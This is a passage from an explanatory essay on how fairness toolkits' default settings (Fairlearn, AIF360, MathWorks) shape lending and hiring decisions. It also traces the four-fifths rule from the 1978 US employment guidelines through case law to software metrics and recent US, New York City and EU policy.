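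Ye and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should ship routers with safe settings because so many people keep the defaults. That advice works for routers because an encrypted network is safer than an open one for almost everybody. It is much harder to apply to fairness criteria because no one setting is safe for every lender. Demographic parity, for example, protects group B from biased repayment records but can lead to loans that its members cannot repay.

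### Alternatives for toolkit designers

#### A required argument

The simplest alternative to a default is to require the user to name a fairness criterion. Fairlearn's retraining tool, ExponentiatedGradient, does not run without one, and neither does AIF360's wrapper for it. Other policy choices still have defaults, including the 0.01 tolerance and an objective that counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally. Fairlearn's user guide shows how to change that objective, using an example that counts a wrong refusal nine times as much as a wrong approval.

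*The Limits of Defaults* cites an organ-donation study in which 79% of people agreed to donate when they had to choose, close to the 82% who agreed when donating was the default. Only 42% agreed when the default was not to donate. Most people in the study apparently preferred to donate, and the unfavourable default suppressed that preference. Developers who have never thought about fairness criteria may have no such preference, and will enter whichever criterion is easiest to find when a toolkit requires one.

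When a toolkit sets no default, users often copy the example in the documentation. In the newer version of AIF360's reject option tool, designed to work with the scikit-learn library, the user supplies the fairness measure. The documentation's example uses the statistical parity difference, the old default. Fairlearn's documentation happens to reduce this problem by varying its examples, with equalized odds in one and equal false negative rates in another. A designer could go further and put a placeholder in the example that stops the program from running until the user replaces it.

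#### A guided choice

A toolkit can also guide the user through the decision, for instance with a decision tree. In Luo and colleagues' prototype, no setting takes effect unless the user has entered it. The user picks a feature such as age, then one of eight metrics, then a threshold between 0% and 100%. The screen then shows the complete criterion, which the user can revise before moving on.

People may choose very different fairness metrics when no default is set. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants who focused on outcomes paired features with metrics 128 times. None of them chose demographic parity, the default in Fairlearn's threshold tool. Only six used the same metric or combination of metrics for every feature they selected. A toolkit that applies one criterion to sex, age and nationality alike would have kept most of them from expressing their choices. The sample is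 too small to show what applicants in general would prefer.

Written advice beside the menu is easier to provide, but it can lead users back to the default. *Constraints*, another page of socialfoundations' documentation for error-parity, recommends equalized odds, which is already the default, when both types of error matter and base rates differ. Those conditions hold in the loan example and in many other problems.

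#### Several metrics at once

Showing several metrics together makes it harder to mistake one of them for a complete measure of fairness. FairAware, Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard, shows two metrics of group fairness and two of individual fairness. It also combines them into an overall score, using weights that the user can change with sliders.

The overall score also depends on defaults. If a group scores 90 on one metric and 40 on another, equal weights give 65, while a weight of three to one gives 77.5 or 52.5. The sliders' starting positions decide the score for everyone who doesn't move them. Participants in a pilot test were confused about how the weighting worked, so the designers explained it more clearly. They also added traffic-light colours to show how serious each value is. The colours help people find problems quickly, but they also act as pass marks. A designer who wants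 to avoid choosing default weights could show the four figures with no total.

#### No pass mark

A measuring tool can report each group's rates with their confidence intervals and leave the judgement to the user. This suits the view, which Fan and Wang repeat, that fairness metrics are choices and not objective facts. It also avoids labelling 0.82 acceptable and 0.79 unacceptable when a lender's sample of 1,500 is too small to tell them apart.

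If a toolkit sets no pass mark, someone still has to decide whether the model is good enough. A lender could see that its model has a ten-point gap and then decide that ten points is acceptable. Leaving out the pass mark works only if the lender has written down its own before seeing the result.

Enforcement tools need a limit because the algorithm must have a target. Requiring users to choose the criterion, tolerance and positive outcome seems the best starting point for these tools, since changing any of the three can reverse a verdict and none has a value that suits everyone. Technical settings, such as the number of thresholds to try, can keep their defaults as long as changing them makes no real difference to who gets a loan.

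### Recording who chose each setting

A lender can't redesign its toolkit, but it can find out which of its policies came from the software. The following procedure needs little more than an afternoon for a small project:

1. Before training, list every setting that could affect who gets a loan. At a minimum, this means the criterion, its formula, the tolerance, the groups, the reference group, the positive outcome, the costs of each kind of error, and the software version.
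2. Get the actual values from the software and save them with the model.
3. Mark each value as chosen or left at its default. Copying a value from a tutorial counts as leaving it.
4. Write down who decided, in what role, and why. If nobody did, write "nobody".
5. Run the test again with at least one reasonable alternative for each setting, and note whether the verdict or the people affected would change.
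6. Send every setting that makes a difference to someone with authority over lending policy, and have that person confirm or change it before release.

In Fairlearn's documentation, the printout of a fitted ThresholdOptimizer lists the settings specified in the example but omits two left at their defaults. In the second step, a record based on that printout would omit the defaults the lender is looking for. The get_params method returns all the settings. MathWorks' function automatically prints its metric, range, reference group and positive class, including any left at their defaults.

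The lender's record might begin like this, if it uses Fairlearn's threshold tool and tests its present model first:

| Setting | Value | Origin | Who decided, and why | What an alternative would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Equal true positive rates | Chosen; the default is demographic parity | Head of lending: people who would repay deserve the same chance of a loan | A selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 would pass the present model |
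| Tolerance | 0.05 | Chosen | Head of lending: a larger gap would be hard to defend to applicants | 0.15 would pass the present model |
| Positive outcome | Loan approved | Chosen | Developer: matches the criterion | The gap would still be 0.10, but would concern people who would not repay |
| Objective | Accuracy | Default | Nobody | Could decide whether group A loses loans or group B gains them |

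The last row of the record shows that the software was allowed to meet the criterion and the tolerance by refusing creditworthy people in group A. Without the record, the head of lending would have approved both and might never have learned this.

Defaults change, so the lender should compare the saved settings with the new ones after every upgrade. Before Fairlearn version 0.7, ThresholdOptimizer always used the model's standard predictions, which for most classifiers are yes-or-no decisions. Fairlearn then announced that from version 0.10 it would use scores by default where the model provides them. Scores allow many more possible thresholds, so the same code run on the same data could approve different people. Google has also changed the defaults of its content filters. If a default has changed, the lender can set the old value explicitly and repeat the fairness test before deciding whether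 to adopt the new one.

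## The four-fifths rule as a software default

The 0.8 in MathWorks' default range comes from a US guideline on hiring. Researchers turned that guideline into a general fairness metric, and toolkits then offered the metric for decisions the guideline does not cover, including loans.

### What the 1978 guidelines require

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white ones, and the Supreme Court ruled them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers call discrimination that doesn't depend on intent disparate impact.

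In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.70, so the agencies would usually investigate further.

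The same paragraph of the guidelines allows for exceptions in both directions:

- A smaller gap can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying.
- A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting produced an unusual pool of applicants.
- When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

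An employer that fails the rule can still keep its hiring test if it validates the test by showing that it predicts or measures job performance. As part of validation, the employer should look for other tests that are about as valid and have less adverse impact.

The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group in employment. The guidelines exclude duties under federal age and disability discrimination laws, and they do not apply to lending. The loan example still shows the arithmetic, because the ratio would be the same if the 1,500 people had applied for jobs.

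### What a court asks for

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, describes three steps in a court case. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

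A selection-rate ratio bears only on the first step of a disparate impact case, and even there a court needs more. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, use the example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn. The right comparison population might be Brooklyn, where the firefighters work, or all of New York City, where the applicants live. Some cases have failed because the comparison population was too broad. A toolkit compares only the people in its data, so it cannot detect that an employer's advertisements discouraged women from applying.

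The parties must also decide which stage of the process to examine. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. Under the guidelines, the agencies usually don't take action over one stage of a process if the final result shows no adverse impact. The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the Black candidates who had failed the test to sue. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants therefore needs to check the screening as well as the final hires.

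Watkins and colleagues write that failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. This is a good reason not to treat 0.8 as a legal verdict. But they slightly overstate the rule's limits by saying that only regulators use it, and only out of court. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court compared pass rates with the 80% standard. On one firefighters' promotion exam in New Haven, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59.

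The city had thrown out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that this was unlawful discrimination against the people who had passed. The gap alone did not give the city strong enough grounds to expect to lose such a claim, since the exams were job-related and nobody had shown that an equally valid alternative existed. An employer whose model fails the rule therefore cannot assume that it may legally override the results based on race.

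### When the rule and a significance test disagree

The lender's ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule. A standard significance test divides the gap by the standard error it would have if both groups had the same underlying approval rate, which is 0.527 across all the applicants:

$$z = \frac{0.56-0.46}{\sqrt{0.527 \times 0.473 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{500}\right)}} \approx 3.7$$

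A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in about one sample in 4,000.

Suppose a small firm hires three of ten women and five of ten men. The ratio of their hiring rates is 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold, but chance could easily explain it. If eight jobs went at random to these 20 people, one sex would get at least two more jobs than the other 65% of the time.

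| People selected | Ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 of 500 and 560 of 1,000 | 0.82 | 3.7 | Passes | Yes |
| 23 of 50 and 56 of 100 | 0.82 | 1.2 | Passes | No |
| 30 of 100 and 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.9 | Fails | Yes |
| 3 of 10 and 5 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | Fails | No |

The two methods disagree because the ratio ignores the number of people and the significance test depends heavily on it. For very small groups, the ratio is nearly useless on its own. If everyone in two groups of ten has a 50% chance of selection, the result will still fail the four-fifths rule 56% of the time.

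Significance tests have the opposite weakness. If an employer hires 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, $z$ is about 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious. Used alone, a significance test would flag trivial differences at huge companies and miss large ones at small firms. This is why the guidelines' exception for smaller gaps requires both statistical and practical significance. If the lender's applicants were seeking jobs, its gap would arguably have both, because group B would need 50 more approvals to match group A's rate. A ratio of 0.82 would therefore not be enough to clear the employer under the guidelines.

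### The case for a simple public threshold

The rule's simplicity has advantages. An employer can apply it with four counts and a calculator, and knows the threshold before it hires anyone. An agency with few staff can use it to decide which of thousands of employers to investigate. Because the agencies published the figure in advance, a company cannot choose a convenient limit after seeing its own results. Watkins and colleagues say little about these advantages because they set aside the rule's use by agencies and discuss only its standing in court.

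The defence is strongest when the rule is a first screen, because someone then looks at the sample size, the job and the alternatives before reaching a conclusion. It is much weaker for software that adjusts decisions until the ratio reaches 0.8 and then stops. MathWorks' function checks nothing further once the threshold is met, and it has no equivalent of the guidelines' exceptions.

Failing the four-fifths screen can also be expensive for employers. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for one common kind of validation study, and argues that such burdens push employers to adjust their hiring by race instead.

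### How the guideline became a metric

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Michael Feldman and colleagues gave the rule a mathematical form. By their definition, a dataset has disparate impact if

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{minority})}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{majority})} \le 0.8$$

Watkins and colleagues trace the changes needed to get from the 1978 text to this formula. The table summarises them.

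| | 1978 guidelines | 2015 metric |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Employment decisions such as hiring and promotion | Any yes-or-no decision |
| Groups compared | Each race, sex or ethnic group | Two groups |
| Reference group | The group with the highest selection rate | The majority |
| Meaning of a low ratio | Usually evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions | Disparate impact by definition |

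Changing the reference group can reverse a result. The three groups used earlier have approval rates of 56% in A, 46% in B and 66% in C. Under the original rule, C is the reference because its rate is highest, and B fails with a ratio of 0.70. If A is the reference because it is the largest group, B passes at 0.82. Pooling B and C, as the metric's two-group form requires, hides the gap altogether.

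The formula also settles a case that the guidelines leave open. The guidelines cover rates below and above four-fifths, but not exactly four-fifths, as when an employer hires four of ten women and five of ten men. Feldman and colleagues' definition counts this case as disparate impact, while MathWorks' default range accepts it.

Watkins and colleagues show that part of the problem can be fixed easily. Dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate and reporting the lowest result would restore the original comparison, and Fairlearn's ratio is already calculated this way. They do not think a better formula is enough, because a formula cannot determine which population is relevant or whether a practice is necessary. They also ask researchers to stop calling the metric "disparate impact", since users may mistake a number with that name for a legal finding. Giving it a plainer name,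 such as "selection-rate ratio", would not make the calculation less useful.

### The threshold in seven toolkits

In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness tools. Six suggested an 80% threshold.

| Tool | Name for the ratio or test | Suggested 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes |
| AI Fairness 360 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | No |
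| Audit-AI | 4/5 test | Yes |
| Salesforce Einstein | Disparate impact | Yes |
| FairPlay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Audit-AI's documentation described the 0.80 threshold as a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC and applied it to decisions outside employment. FairPlay's product measures fairness in mortgage lending, where the 1978 employment guidelines do not apply.

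Aequitas also applied the band from 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics. Its main example counted any disparity measure within the band as fair, including the one for false positive rates. This gives the lender contradictory results. Group B's true positive rate is 0.88 times group A's, which passes, but its false negative rate is 1.5 times group A's, which fails. Both ratios describe the same 180 creditworthy people whom the lender turned away. The guidelines don't settle which ratio to use, because they apply the four-fifths figure only to selection rates.

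Watkins and colleagues praise Fairlearn for suggesting no threshold, but they also found a data scientist who looked for one there, didn't find it, and then found and used the 80% figure in AI Fairness 360. Leaving a number out of one toolkit may therefore not keep it out of a project when another toolkit supplies it, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

Fairlearn's user guide now warns that people often misapply the four-fifths rule, but other software has kept the older approach. MathWorks introduced its threshold function in 2023, the year after the survey, and named the default metric "DisparateImpact". The documentation's worked example predicts whether people in US census data earn more than $50,000. The model predicts high incomes for women at 0.74 times the rate for men, and the function adjusts the predictions to bring the ratio into the default range. The guidelines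 don't apply to this example because it involves no applicants and no selection decision.

### US federal policy since April 2025

The federal government has turned against the guidelines themselves. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed ending disparate-impact liability under the main federal law on credit discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules under Title VI, the law that covers recipients of federal funds.

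On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office argues that liability for unequal results alone pressures employers to hire by race to avoid being sued. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to uncover practices that were probably intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and the like would count as job-related from the start.

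The opinion never mentions the four-fifths figure, but its reasoning casts doubt on the legality of software that adjusts decisions to reach it. An employer that lowers the threshold for one race until the ratio is 0.8 is making the kind of race-based decision that the Office of Legal Counsel objects to. *Griggs* is one difficulty for the office's narrower reading of the law, because the Supreme Court found liability in that case although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the facts still suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

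The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII or state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. An employer that abandoned its checks because of the opinion could still lose a lawsuit.

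The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes two proposals from July, one to rescind the guidelines' interpretive rules and one to rescind the duty to keep records. The existing requirements stay in force until any changes take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review.

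Withdrawal would leave the 80% figure without an official source. Disparate impact would remain in Title VII, because only Congress or the courts can remove it, and the figure would stay in MathWorks' function until somebody changed the code. Losing the records might matter more in practice, since an employer that no longer records applicants' race and sex cannot calculate a ratio to compare with any threshold.

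### Laws that name a metric and laws that do not

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. For tools that select candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can stay in use, although publishing that figure could invite a discrimination claim under another law.

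For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

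Official enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

EU law specifies no metric or threshold. Its equality directives prohibit apparently neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that let only people with two years' service claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this gap did not look large enough by itself, but added that a smaller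 gap could count if it persisted over a long period.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems for hiring and for scoring individuals' credit as high-risk. It requires their providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps against them, but it doesn't specify how to measure the result. A European lender that keeps MathWorks' default therefore cannot cite the AI Act to support 0.8, and would need its own justification for the metric and the limit.
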